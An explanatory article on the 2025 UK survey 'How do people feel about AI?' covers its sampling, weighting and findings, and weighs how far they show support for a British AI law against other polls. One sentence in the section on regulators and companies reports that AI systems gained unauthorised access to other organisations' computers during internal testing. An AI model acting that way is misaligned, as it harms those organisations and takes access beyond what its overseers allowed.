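# The 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute survey on AI, and its use in the argument over a British AI law

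## What is the survey, and how was it carried out?

*How do people feel about AI?* (2025) is a survey of public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) in the United Kingdom. Two research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, designed it. The National Centre for Social Research (NatCen), an independent research agency, surveyed 3,513 adults in October and November 2024, and the Ada Lovelace Institute published the results on 25 March 2025. This was the second wave of the survey. The first, published in June 2023, had just over 4,000 respondents in Great Britain.

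In the 2025 survey's most quoted finding, 72% of people said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. This figure became political because Labour's 2024 manifesto, quoted at the time by Computer Weekly, had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and no bill had followed. There was still no bill in December 2026. The government wanted common international safeguards first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

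### The institutes and the money

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018 with the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society and six other bodies. The Ada Lovelace Institute's stated mission is to make data and AI "work for people and society". Nuffield also funds it, and the institute's *Our funders* describes it as independent of government, universities and the private sector.

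The Turing has closer ties to the state. It is the national institute for data science and AI, founded in 2015. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella organisation for the public research councils, lists the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council among the institute's backers in *The Alan Turing Institute*. UKRI has since reviewed the Turing. *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* reports that the panel recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, which leaves no obvious place for surveys of public opinion.

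Public money also paid for the 2025 survey, which was part of a programme called Public Voices in AI. The programme ran from April 2024 to March 2025 and received £850,000 from UKRI, according to the University of Sheffield's *Public Voices in AI*. The Digital Good Network at Sheffield led it, with the two institutes, University College London and the consultancy Elgon Social Research as partners. The money covered far more than the survey, including up to £195,000 for projects with groups that AI affects badly or that research on AI tends to miss. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public voices in AI* describes the survey as one of the institute's two main contributions, alongside a qualitative study with community researchers in Belfast, Southampton and Lambeth. The programme's focus on people whom research overlooks largely explains how the institutes drew their sample.

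### The first wave

For the first wave, the institutes surveyed 4,010 adults in England, Scotland and Wales in November and December 2022, using a panel belonging to the research company Kantar. Of these, 252 answered by telephone. The institutes' report, *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), covered 17 uses of AI, from facial recognition on phones to autonomous weapons. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks after fieldwork began, so the answers date from just before chatbots became an everyday topic.

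The first wave covered 17 uses of AI. To keep the questionnaire to about 20 minutes, the researchers asked each person about nine of them, so most uses were put to only part of the sample. This left even fewer answers from small groups. The first wave had 90 Black respondents, and the institutes judged its sample too small for sound estimates of differences between ethnic minorities. Roshni Modhvadia, a senior researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute and one of the 2025 report's four authors, later discussed this problem in a talk to other researchers. In her slides, *How do people feel about AI?*, she described voices "getting lost" inside a nationally representative sample, and the split questionnaire as making this worse. The second wave changed both the sample and the questionnaire in response.

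### From the panel to 3,513 answers

NatCen drew the new sample from its Opinion Panel, a probability panel, which means a standing group of survey respondents recruited by random selection. It selects people at random for studies such as the British Social Attitudes survey, interviews them, and then asks whether it may contact them again. Most online panels are made up of people who signed up to take surveys, often for money. NatCen's panel members usually get a shopping voucher too, but they could not sign themselves up.

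The method of recruitment matters because people who volunteer for a panel may differ from those who do not in ways that age and region don't show. NatCen says volunteer panels miss non-voters and people less engaged in society, for example. NatCen sells access to its own panel and so has an interest in the argument, but an academic review by Cornesse and colleagues (2020) also found that probability samples were generally more accurate. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a later survey on a related subject, illustrates the risk. Its 2,002 participants were recruited through the online platform Prolific and matched to the population on age, gender and region, but 58.9% had a university degree and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good.

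NatCen invited a random subsample of 5,650 panel members to take part in the 2025 survey. Between 25 October and 24 November 2024, 3,513 of them completed it, a response rate of 62%. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that 3,291 people (94%) answered online and 222 answered by telephone, because they did not use the internet or preferred to talk. Unlike the first wave, this one included Northern Ireland, with 156 respondents.

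The 62% is the share of invited panel members who answered. All of those invited had already agreed to an earlier interview and then to further contact, so the figure excludes people who refused at either stage. Random selection protects against people signing themselves up for the panel, but those selected can still refuse to take part.

### Weighting and oversampling

The institutes oversampled certain groups, meaning they deliberately included more people from those groups than their share of the population would supply. A nationally representative sample of ordinary size usually contains too few members of a small minority for researchers to report their views separately.

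Weighting then corrects the national figures by counting some answers more and others less, so that the sample matches the population. For example, if a group made up 4% of the population but 6% of a sample, each of its members would count as two-thirds of a person in the national result, while members of underrepresented groups would count as more than one. The group would have its correct share of the total, and researchers would still have the extra interviews when they looked at the group by itself. In the 2025 survey, the weights also adjusted for each person's chance of selection and for differences in who responded. All the published percentages are weighted unless otherwise stated, but the group sizes below are unweighted counts of people.

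| Group | How the researchers defined it | Respondents | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Asian British | Ethnic background | 433 | 12% |
| Black or Black British | Ethnic background | 198 | 6% |
| Low income | Household income of £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size | 1,319 | 38% |
| Low digital skills | Unable to do at least one task in each of five areas, such as communicating or buying online | 962 | 27% |

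A person can belong to several of these groups, so the rows do not add up to the total number of people. The institutes said they chose the groups because surveys often miss such people and because some uses of AI affect them differently. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* cites research in which facial recognition systems classified white men's faces more accurately than those of darker-skinned women. A system that helps decide who receives welfare benefits will matter most to people who might need to claim them.

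The researchers aimed for at least 380 respondents in each minority ethnic group, which would give a margin of error of about five percentage points either way for a result near 50%, assuming a simple random sample. They reached the target only for Asian respondents. NatCen invited all 353 Black members of its panel, and 198 answered. That widens the margin to about seven points, and weighting usually widens it further. A gap of four or five points between Black respondents and the general public could therefore be due to chance, though a large gap is unlikely to be. For the whole sample of 3,513, the equivalent margin is under two points before weighting, so chance error has little effect on the headline results.

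The institutes considered nine survey providers before choosing NatCen, and they blame the shortfall on the panels available in Britain and on their own budget. They also concede that "Asian" and "Black" are very broad labels. The sample was too small to separate, for example, people of Bangladeshi, Pakistani and Chinese background, whose experiences of AI may have little in common. The institutes also did not examine in depth how ethnicity, income and other characteristics combine.

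The researchers had trouble identifying digitally excluded people because the panel held little information about its members' skills, devices or ability to pay for a connection. They therefore recruited using a rough measure of internet access, which covered people who had no access or went online less than once a week, and some weekly users who mostly did surveys by telephone or had given no email address. They could apply the fuller test of five skill areas only when they analysed the answers. They think their findings probably under-represent people with few digital skills, even after the oversampling.

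Using the same data, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial intelligence*, a chapter of NatCen's British Social Attitudes report, that people with basic digital skills were more likely than those without to choose laws and regulations as something that would make them comfortable. A sample with too few people who lack these skills would therefore probably overstate the 72% figure, but not by much.

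### What respondents were asked about

The questionnaire first covered people's confidence in using digital technology. Respondents then read a definition of AI as the use of computers to perform complex tasks that people commonly think require human reasoning and logic. They also read that AI systems typically analyse large amounts of data to find patterns and achieve particular goals, that they can sometimes act without human direction, and that they can generate text, images, music or video. The definition in the first wave, from before the chatbot boom, had not mentioned generated content.

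After that came eight uses of AI:

- facial recognition in policing and surveillance
- assessing whether someone is eligible for welfare benefits
- assessing the risk of cancer from a scan
- assessing how likely someone is to repay a loan
- general-purpose large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT
- mental health chatbots
- robotic care assistants, for physical tasks in places such as hospitals and nursing homes
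- driverless cars

Six of the eight uses came from the first wave, while large language models and mental health chatbots were new. This time every respondent answered on every use, which kept the samples of small groups as large as possible. This meant dropping 11 of the original 17 uses, including job recruitment and targeted advertising, and left little room to ask in detail about people's experience of particular technologies.

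For each use, people said whether they had heard of it, how beneficial they thought it was and, in a separate question, how much it concerned them. They also picked specific benefits and worries from lists.

The institutes had set out the case for this approach in the first wave. "AI" has no agreed definition, and only 13% of respondents to a 2022 government tracker survey said they could explain the term fully. One person answering a question about "AI" may be thinking of a film robot and another of a spam filter. Opinion also varies sharply by use. In the first wave, 88% thought AI beneficial for detecting the risk of cancer, while 72% were concerned about driverless cars, and an average of the two would hide that difference. Asking about benefit and concern separately also helps, because people often feel both. Over half of first-wave respondents worried that doctors might rely too heavily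 on the cancer technology, even though most thought it beneficial.

The survey's most political number, the 72%, comes from the second part of the questionnaire, which covered decision-making, safety and regulation. The comfort question that produced it asked about "AI technologies being used" in general, the broad kind of question the institutes had set out to avoid in the first part. Respondents had by then considered eight uses and what might go wrong with each, so they at least had a shared set of examples in mind.

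The Ada Lovelace Institute has put the raw data from both waves on the code-sharing site GitHub, so anyone can check the results. It has also posted data tables, a codebook and a technical report containing the full questionnaire there. A separate website, Attitudes to AI, presents the findings. The Data Resources Training Network's *Attitudes to AI*, a short guide for researchers, asks users to apply the weights in every analysis. Without the weights, people on low incomes would make up 38% of any national figure because the institutes deliberately recruited more of them.

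## What did people say about AI and who should control it?

### Laws, regulators and companies

The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute gave people a list of eight measures and asked them to choose any that would make them more comfortable with AI. The most popular choice, at 72% (up from 62% in the first wave), was laws and regulations that ban some uses of technology and set rules for how all AI is used. Clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision came second with 65%, and 61% wanted specific information on how an AI system had made a decision about them. The list also included more human involvement, regular checks for discrimination and approval by a government regulator.

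Respondents could choose more than one answer when asked who should be most responsible for making sure AI is safe to use, and 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% the companies developing AI. In the first wave, when respondents could choose at most two answers, 41% chose the regulator.

On this question, people aged 18 to 44 chose companies more often than regulators, and those over 55 did the reverse. The survey's first wave had a similar pattern, with 43% of people aged 18 to 24 choosing the companies, against 17% of those over 55. NatCen describes younger adults in the 2025 survey as leaning toward "company-led oversight", which goes further than the survey question, because someone can hold a company responsible for the safety of its product without wanting it to supervise itself.

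Answers also differed between the four nations. In Northern Ireland, 48% chose an oversight committee with citizen involvement, compared with 30% in England. The institutes suggest that people in Northern Ireland may know more about citizens' assemblies or have less trust in the other bodies on the list. They did not test whether the difference was statistically significant, because they had so few respondents in Northern Ireland.

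The powers question came closest to the content of a possible law. The institutes asked how important it was that the government or independent regulators, and not private companies alone, had the power to:

- take a harmful AI product out of use
- keep watch on the risks that AI systems pose
- develop safety standards for the use of AI
- get information about the safety of AI systems from their developers

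They chose these four with a future AI bill in mind. At the time, British law did not require regular safety testing of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which companies build other products. Regulators could restrict the sale of AI products only in narrow sectors such as medical devices.

In the survey, 88% said it was important for the government or regulators to be able to stop a product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. The institutes also report that "over 75%" thought it "very important" for the government or regulators to have this set of powers. The second figure excludes weaker answers, such as "fairly important".

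The Ada Lovelace Institute's press release for the survey, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), uses looser wording. It describes the same 75% as wanting government or regulators, rather than private companies alone, to "oversee AI safety". But people had rated the importance of particular powers rather than chosen an overseer. When they chose who should be most responsible, the regulator got 58%, no more than the companies. The two results are compatible, because a person can want companies to make safe products and also want a regulator who can step in when they fail to.

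### Decisions made by AI

Most people (63%) were uncomfortable with AI systems making decisions that affect their lives. The figure was slightly higher among people on low incomes (68%) and people with low digital skills (69%).

The institutes then told respondents that AI systems are often meant to decide faster and more accurately than a person could, but that it may not always be possible to explain how a system reached its decision. Respondents picked one of four statements about this trade-off. Only 8% agreed that the most accurate decision matters more than an explanation, while 37% thought that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. About 25% would let AI decide but wanted an explanation every time, even if that made decisions less accurate. People aged 18 to 34 most often chose the fourth statement, that an explanation is needed only in some circumstances.

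The institutes add the 37% and the 25% and conclude that 62% think an explanation should always come with a decision. That is fair, but the 37% rejected AI decisions altogether, so they did not really choose between explanation and accuracy. Among the other respondents, those who always wanted an explanation still outnumbered those who put accuracy first by about three to one.

The institutes see little change here since the first wave, when 10% put accuracy first. However, the combined share for the two strictest statements has risen nine points since then, from 53% to 62%. NatCen's summary of the 2025 survey gives 31% for the view that humans should always decide, which is the first-wave figure.

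### Attitudes to particular uses

People were often much more positive about specific uses than these general answers suggest. For example, 86% thought AI beneficial for assessing the risk of cancer from a scan, and 85% expected it to detect cancer earlier. But 64% worried that doctors would rely on it too heavily, and 41% that it would be hard to understand how it reached its conclusions. People may be more positive about this use because they imagine a doctor using the scan result rather than a machine deciding their treatment.

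The table gives the results for six other uses. "Beneficial" and "concerned" both combine the answers "very" and "fairly".

| Use of AI | Beneficial | Concerned | Had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% | 90% |
| Large language models | 63% | 47% | 61% |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% | 24% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 47% | 59% | 18% |
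| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% | 93% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% | 25% |

Facial recognition had the most support, and 89% of people thought it would help the police find wanted criminals and missing persons faster. But 57% worried about the police relying on it too heavily, and 54% worried about it leading to false accusations. Driverless cars were the least popular use, though 63% still thought they would make travel easier for some groups, such as disabled people.

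People's worries differed by use. With robotic care assistants, 82% feared that patients would miss out on human contact. With welfare assessments, 60% thought AI would be worse than a welfare officer at taking account of individual circumstances. The most common worry about large language models was that users would lose their problem-solving or critical thinking skills (66%).

Only 7% of people had used a mental health chatbot, compared with 40% who had used a large language model. The institutes say the 7% is about two million people, which seems to be a mistake, because 7% of the population figure they cite (68.3 million) is nearly five million.

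Concern has grown since the first wave, while views of the benefits have hardly changed. Concern rose most about the use of AI in welfare assessments, from 44% to 59%. Most people had never heard of this use before the survey, so many were probably reacting to the idea rather than to anything they had seen or read. The institutes report increases for all six uses that appeared in both waves. NatCen counts only five, leaving out driverless cars, where concern went from 72% to 75%.

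### The net benefit score

To compare the uses, the institutes calculated a net benefit score by subtracting each person's rating of concern from their rating of benefit. Both ratings had four steps, from "not at all" to "very", so scores could range from -3 to +3, as Sippy and colleagues explain in their British Social Attitudes chapter. For example, someone who thinks AI for cancer scans is "very beneficial" (4) and is "not very concerned" about it (2) would score +2.

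The average score for cancer scans was 1.34, the highest of the eight uses but down from 1.58 in the first wave. Facial recognition scored 1.17, down from 1.23, and large language models scored 0.38. Robotic care assistants were close to an even balance, at -0.07. Mental health chatbots scored -0.56, meaning that concern outweighed benefit by about half a step.

A score near zero is hard to interpret. Someone who finds a technology very beneficial and very concerning gets a zero, and so does someone who sees no benefit and has no concerns. These two people might want different things from a regulator.

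Some respondents have no score, presumably because they answered "don't know" to one of the two questions. Among the people Sippy and colleagues classed as left-wing or right-wing, about 95% had a score for facial recognition but only 77% had one for mental health chatbots. The averages for less familiar uses therefore leave out many people who had no firm opinion.

### Harms, data and representation

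The institutes asked people how often they had come across four kinds of online harm that AI might have generated. Two-thirds (67%) had come across at least one of them a few times or more, and 39% had done so many times. False information was the most common (61%), followed by financial fraud and deepfakes, which are fake images or videos that look real (58% each), and then content promoting violence, abuse or hate (39%).

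In its press release, the Ada Lovelace Institute calls this "AI-related harm". But for each of the four harms, at least 20% of people were unsure whether AI had been involved, and a person who receives a fraudulent email usually can't check whether AI wrote it. The 67% is therefore better evidence of how often people encounter these harms online than of how often AI causes them. Nearly everyone (94%) was at least somewhat concerned about the spread of harmful AI-generated content.

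People aged 18 to 24 reported the most exposure to deepfakes, with 85% saying they had seen them. The sample included only 73 people of that age, so the margin of error is about eight points either way, even before weighting. But their figure is 27 points higher than that of the population as a whole, a gap that is probably not due to chance.

Most people (83%) were concerned about public bodies sharing data about them with private companies to train AI systems, and only 3% did not know. In the survey's first wave, people also distrusted companies more than other developers. When asked about outside organisations building a system to assess welfare claims, 66% were concerned about private companies and 42% about universities.

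Half of respondents felt current decisions about AI did not represent their views and values, while 27% felt they did. Older people were more likely to feel unrepresented. The share was 57% among those aged 65 to 74 and 40% among those aged 18 to 24.

### Differences between groups

Facial recognition in policing concerned 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the public as a whole. The 18-point gap for Black respondents is well outside the margin of error. In both groups, more than 60% worried that the technology would lead to false accusations. Black respondents were also more concerned about welfare assessments (71% against 59%).

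Black and Asian respondents were not more negative than the public about AI in general. 80% of both groups thought large language models beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. They were most concerned about the state using AI to make judgements about people. The difference in concern about facial recognition remained when Sippy and colleagues took account of income, age, education, digital skills and political views.

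People on low incomes saw less net benefit in most of the uses than people on higher incomes, and this difference also held when the institutes controlled for other characteristics. For example, 48% of people on low incomes thought robotic care assistants could be beneficial, compared with 55% of the public. The institutes suggest that worries about fairness and bias may explain the difference, since AI could affect decisions on welfare benefits or loans, but the survey did not test this.

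Large language models are an exception to the pattern of greater worry. 42% of people on low incomes and 38% of people with low digital skills were concerned about them, compared with 47% of the public. Only 41% of people with low digital skills thought these models beneficial, compared with 63% of the public. Since this group saw less benefit and felt less concern, the likeliest explanation is that the technology mattered less to them.

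### Political views

In July 2025, Sippy and colleagues examined whether people's political values were related to their answers. NatCen's panel members had already answered standard questions that place them on two scales, one from left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. The second scale measures how much weight people put on social order (authoritarian) relative to personal freedom (libertarian). The researchers compared the third of respondents at one end of each scale with the third at the other, about 1,080 people in each group. The scales measure values, so the results do not show how any party's supporters feel about AI.

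People on the right saw more net benefit in every use except driverless cars, where the two sides were equally negative. The gap was widest for welfare assessments, with an average score of 0.2 on the right and -0.6 on the left. It was almost as wide for facial recognition (1.5 and 0.8). Both sides saw similar benefits, and most of the difference came from greater concern on the left. 63% of people on the left feared that facial recognition could lead to false accusations, compared with 45% on the right.

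On the other scale, authoritarians were much keener on facial recognition than libertarians were (1.6 against 0.7) and more positive about welfare assessments. Libertarians were less negative about driverless cars. As Sippy and colleagues point out, people were most divided over uses in which the state exercises power over individuals.

NatCen's press release for the chapter, *Political attitudes shape public perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2025), describes attitudes to AI as "strongly influenced" by political values. The chapter describes the link more cautiously. In its statistical models, political values, ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education together explained 16% of the variation in scores for facial recognition and between 1% and 9% for the other uses of AI, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

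Sippy and colleagues had expected people on the right to be less keen on regulation. In earlier American research, conservatives tended to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight of it. In Britain, the researchers found majorities for laws and regulations at both ends of both scales:

| Would make them more comfortable | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulations | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
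| Approval by a government regulator | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |

The chapter's summary exaggerates slightly when it calls support "equally high" on the left and right. The gaps of six and ten points on laws and regulations are small, but remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other characteristics. Even so, a right-wing party that opposed regulation could not assume that people who share its values would find its opposition reassuring.

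Income and digital skills were more closely related to the answers than politics was. Other things being equal, people with higher incomes had about 1.7 times the odds of choosing laws and regulations, and so did people with basic digital skills. But people with low incomes or few digital skills were more likely to be uncomfortable with AI making decisions about their lives. So some of the people most uneasy about AI were less likely to say that a law would reassure them. They may expect less protection from the law, or they may just have ticked fewer boxes on a long list.

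## How far do the answers show support for an AI law?

### What the comfort question measures

The survey asked what, if anything, would make people more comfortable with AI technologies being used, and 72% ticked laws and regulations to "prohibit certain uses of technologies, and guide the use of all AI technologies". NatCen summarises this by saying that 72% "support laws regulating AI use".

It is reasonable to guess that most of these people support an AI law, but they did not say so. They could tick all eight measures on the list, and the question did not mention a specific bill or any drawback, such as slower innovation or higher prices. Someone could honestly say that a law would make them more comfortable and still think the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. The question also did not specify new laws, so some people may have had existing rules in mind, such as data protection law,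 which already covers many uses of AI.

The figure could also understate support for a law. People who are already comfortable with AI may want a law but have no reason to tick the box, and the same is true of people who dislike AI so much that nothing would make them comfortable with it.

Others besides NatCen have treated comfort as support. The first wave's report used its 62% figure to conclude that most people in Britain "support regulation of AI". Sippy and colleagues, who used the 2025 data, describe the answers as a "preference for government regulation". The Ada Lovelace Institute kept to the original meaning in its press release, which says that laws would "increase their comfort".

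Even if the answer measures support, it matches the promised AI bill only loosely. Labour pledged to bind the few companies that develop the most powerful models, while the survey item described bans on some uses and rules for all AI. Respondents had also just considered eight uses of AI, most of which involve a police force, bank, hospital or benefits office. Of the eight, only large language models would clearly bring to mind the companies Labour pledged to bind.

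People were also more likely to be reassured by laws than by a government regulator's approval, which is one of the main things a law might set up. In each of the four political groups that Sippy and colleagues compared, the share who ticked a regulator's approval was at least 13 points below the share who ticked laws. So at least 13% of each group ticked laws but not a regulator's approval.

The question about powers is closer to what a bill would contain, but it also mentioned no cost. Its best-known result (88%) is about stopping products that pose a risk of serious harm to the public, and few people would call that unimportant.

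### Regulators and companies

The summary of the 2025 report gives 58% as the share of people who want "both an independent regulator and AI companies" to be responsible for safe use. The Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute found that 58% chose a regulator and 58% chose companies. The share who chose both could therefore be anywhere from 16% (58 + 58 − 100) to 58%, and would be about 34% if the two choices were unrelated. Younger people leaned towards companies and older people towards regulators, which makes a complete overlap very unlikely. The published data would give the exact share.

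People can also choose companies and still support regulation. In 2026, after reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked who was most responsible for such incidents. Most respondents (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, and only 8% chose the government or regulators. Yet 61% supported stricter government regulation of how companies test AI, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage, and just 24% favoured self-regulation by the industry.

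### Did support for laws grow?

The share choosing laws and regulations rose from 62% in the first wave to 72% in the 2025 survey. Chance is an unlikely cause. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error on a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave the answer and n is the number of people in the sample:

- First wave: 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 4,010) = 1.5 percentage points
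- 2025 survey: 1.96 × √(0.72 × 0.28 / 3,513) = 1.5 percentage points

The margin of error on the difference between the two figures is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. The ten-point rise is nearly five times as large.

Weighting makes the true margins wider. Statisticians call the resulting increase in variance the design effect. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, which covers a December 2025 survey of British attitudes to AI, gives a margin of 2.7 points for an effective base of 2,774 people. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 1.9 points, so the design effect was about two. The same design effect in both waves of the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey would raise the margin on the difference from 2.1 points to 3.0. The design effect would have to be above 20 for that margin to reach ten points.

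Adding Northern Ireland, which the first wave left out, explains very little of the rise because it has only about 3% of the UK's population. Even if every adult there had chosen laws and regulations in 2024, the figure for Great Britain would still have been 71%.

The question itself hardly changed. The item on laws had the same wording in both waves, apart from a comma, and people could tick as many measures as they liked each time. About 94% of respondents answered online in both waves. But other differences remain:

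- **The panel.** Kantar and NatCen both recruit at random, but different people may agree to join.
- **The list.** It had seven measures in the first wave and eight in the second.
- **The definition of AI.** Only the second one mentioned generated content.
- **The earlier questions.** In the first wave, everyone answered questions about unlocking a phone with facial recognition, and some about robotic vacuum cleaners. The 2025 survey dropped these fairly harmless uses, so people came to the comfort question with more serious ones in mind. But it also dropped autonomous weapons, which had worried 71% of those who answered on them, so the overall effect could go either way.

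A rough comparison with another item on the list suggests that part of the ten-point increase in the share choosing laws and regulations was not specific to laws. The share who wanted clear procedures for appealing to a human also rose six points, from 59% to 65%, although the institutes changed that item's wording slightly. Both shares would rise if the second group of respondents was more inclined to tick boxes or more uneasy about AI in general.

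The institutes describe comparisons between the waves as "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence of changes over time", because the samples differ and the survey did not follow the same people. They still refer to a "rise in demand for laws and regulation" in the same report. Demand probably did rise, since concern about most uses of AI also grew, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

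The rise from 41% to 58% for an independent regulator is much weaker evidence, because the institutes almost certainly raised or dropped the limit on how many answers people could choose. In the first wave, people could choose at most two of the seven bodies listed, and the shares for all seven added up to 171%. In the 2025 survey, the regulator (58%), companies (58%), international standards bodies (about 35%) and an oversight committee with citizen involvement (about 30%) add up to about 180%. With a limit of two, the total could not exceed 200%, which would leave only about 20 points for scientists, the government and the organisations using AI combined. But in Wales, 37% chose scientists and researchers, just one of those three options.

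The figures for companies support the same conclusion. In the first wave, no answer except the regulator got more than 26%, so the share choosing companies must have risen by at least 32 points, almost twice the rise for the regulator. It's hard to believe that public opinion moved so far towards companies in two years. People who are allowed more answers can add companies or a regulator without thinking any better of either.

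### Polls that asked about regulation

Later polls included more direct questions about regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 adults in September 2025, and King's College London published a poll in May 2026. The table shows their results alongside those of the consultancy KPMG (2025), YouGov and the research company Public First (2024).

| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
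| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025 | Importance of independent regulation | 89% important |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025 | Proof of safety before release | 89% in favour |
| KPMG, 2025 | Whether AI regulation is required | 80% yes |
| King's College London, 2026 | Close regulation, even if it slows development | Two-thirds in favour |
| YouGov, 2026 | Stricter government regulation of testing | 61% in favour |
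| Public First, 2024 | Responsible development or staying at the technological frontier, even if countries like China take the lead | 43% responsible development, 39% frontier |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025 | Lighter rules to keep up with other countries | 38% accept |

These polls used different samples and took place at different times, so the gaps between them do not precisely measure the effect of wording. But support is highest where the question mentions no drawback. The King's College London result is more useful than the 89% figures for the argument about a law, because supporting regulation meant accepting slower development. Support seems to be weaker still when the question mentions competition with other countries. About four in ten people put competition first in both polls that mentioned it, even though one of those polls came from an institute that campaigns for regulation.

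Questions that ask people to agree or disagree with a single statement are also prone to what survey researchers call acquiescence. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, out of politeness or because it takes less effort than thinking of objections. This matters most when people have no firm opinion, and many have none on the regulation of AI. A statement such as "AI requires regulation" also gives only one side, so people have to think of the case against it themselves. Asking them to choose between two opposing statements reduces the problem.

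In *Large Language Models in the UK*, 77% of people agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% agreed that they felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% agreed with both. Many people do feel both, but their answers do not show what they would choose if pursuing the benefits conflicted with reducing the risks. Poll results also depend on how easily respondents can say they have no opinion. In King's College London's *AI and the future of work*, between a quarter and a third of respondents chose "don't know" for each of a series of statements about AI.

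Public First's polls show how much framing can change the result. In March 2023, 62% of UK adults supported a new government agency to regulate AI models, similar to the one that regulates medicines. In 2024, according to ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), 56% wanted caution before new laws. Opinion could have changed, but the two answers are also compatible, because a new agency sounds like protection and caution sounds sensible in any context. An advocate on either side could quote the more convenient result. AI has developed for two more years since the 2024 figures, so they are a better guide to the effect of wording than to current opinion.

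Polls that ask about particular measures come closer to testing support for a bill. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports 71% support for a licensing system and 74% for making the government's AI safety institute a regulator. ControlAI campaigns for these measures and ran the poll with YouGov. The results show that support persists when proposals are specific, but not how people would weigh a licensing system against its drawbacks.

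The clearest evidence on trade-offs comes from an experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). The researchers surveyed over 14,000 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,029 in the UK. Respondents saw pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals and chose the one they preferred from each pair, so they could not ask for everything at once, as people could when answering the comfort question. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. Varying these features let the researchers estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

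Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44% of the time. They also preferred government over companies and international over national rules, but by margins only about a quarter as large. People in the UK had one of the strongest preferences for safety, and they also preferred government authority and international rules. Their preference for international rules gives some support to a government that wants international safeguards first, though the experiment did not measure whether people think Britain should wait for them.

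A safety-first proposal could still be mild, and every proposal in the experiment was for some kind of regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg also found no clear preference between government and company authority over AI in the workplace, although people favoured government for policing and warfare. So people may want a state regulator more for some uses of AI than for others. A question about "AI" in general cannot show that difference.

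Diffusion's December 2025 survey also used trade-offs. Its *UK AI Compass Report* describes majorities for regulation of between three to one and seven to one on the four clearest trade-offs, but nearly balanced opinion on digital identity and the sharing of NHS data. The report calls this "a settled consensus", which fits the first four results better than the other two. The survey also found that 85% want stronger laws to make AI safe, but this is less informative because such laws are hard to oppose.

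The sample matters as well as the wording. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, which used volunteers from an online platform, 93% of respondents had used a large language model. The same report cites a 2026 study by the polling company Ipsos for the BBC that put the figure at 58%. People who use AI far more than the rest of the population may well have different views on regulating it. The 2025 survey therefore has a better sample for measuring opinion, even though some of the later polls have better questions.

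### Trust as an alternative explanation

The same unease about AI can support a different policy. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI* uses an Ipsos survey of 3,727 adults from May and June 2025. It treats low public trust as an obstacle to the spread of AI. To speed up adoption, it proposes building trust by engaging the public and giving people good reasons to trust AI. Helen Margetts co-wrote both this study and the 2025 survey.

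The study draws on the 2025 survey, but it cites the finding that people are more positive about clearly defined uses with tangible benefits, such as detecting cancer. *New report calls for decisive government action*, the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement of the study, says governments should make sure AI is safe and effective and also build "healthy public attitudes" towards it.

The wording of the comfort question fits this interpretation fairly well, because asking what would make people more comfortable with AI being used is close to asking what would make them accept it. If the goal is trust, a law is only one possible way to achieve it. Many people also wanted a way to appeal to a human (65%) or an explanation of decisions about them (61%), and a public body could offer both without waiting for Parliament. Sippy and colleagues say that, at a minimum, the public would support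 more funding to help existing regulators deal with AI.

Supporters of a law can accept the argument about trust. The institutes warn in the 2025 report that a lack of protection could lead to low adoption or a backlash. Parker (2025), in *Great public expectations*, argued on behalf of the Ada Lovelace Institute that AI should be "safe before sale", because this would build public confidence and help deployment. The disagreement is about whether trust can grow enough without binding rules. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's later poll, 89% supported an independent regulator with powers of enforcement, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Only 10% of people in the Diffusion survey had confidence in voluntary guidelines from the industry.

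The evidence is mixed on whether engagement would make people more positive about AI. In the 2025 survey, people who had heard of a use of AI tended to see more net benefit in it, except for facial recognition and large language models. But in the first wave, people who felt well informed about new technology were less positive about facial recognition, and those who knew about targeted advertising on social media were more worried by it. These are only correlations, and people who like a technology may be more likely to read about it. The Tony Blair Institute also found that people with good personal experiences of AI remained concerned about its effects on society. Familiarity alone is therefore unlikely to remove the demand for rules.

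### How much regulation matters to voters

None of these polls shows how AI regulation ranks beside issues such as the health service, immigration or the cost of living. People can support an AI law without considering it when they vote, so it is hard to judge whether a government would lose votes by delaying a bill, even if a large majority wanted one.

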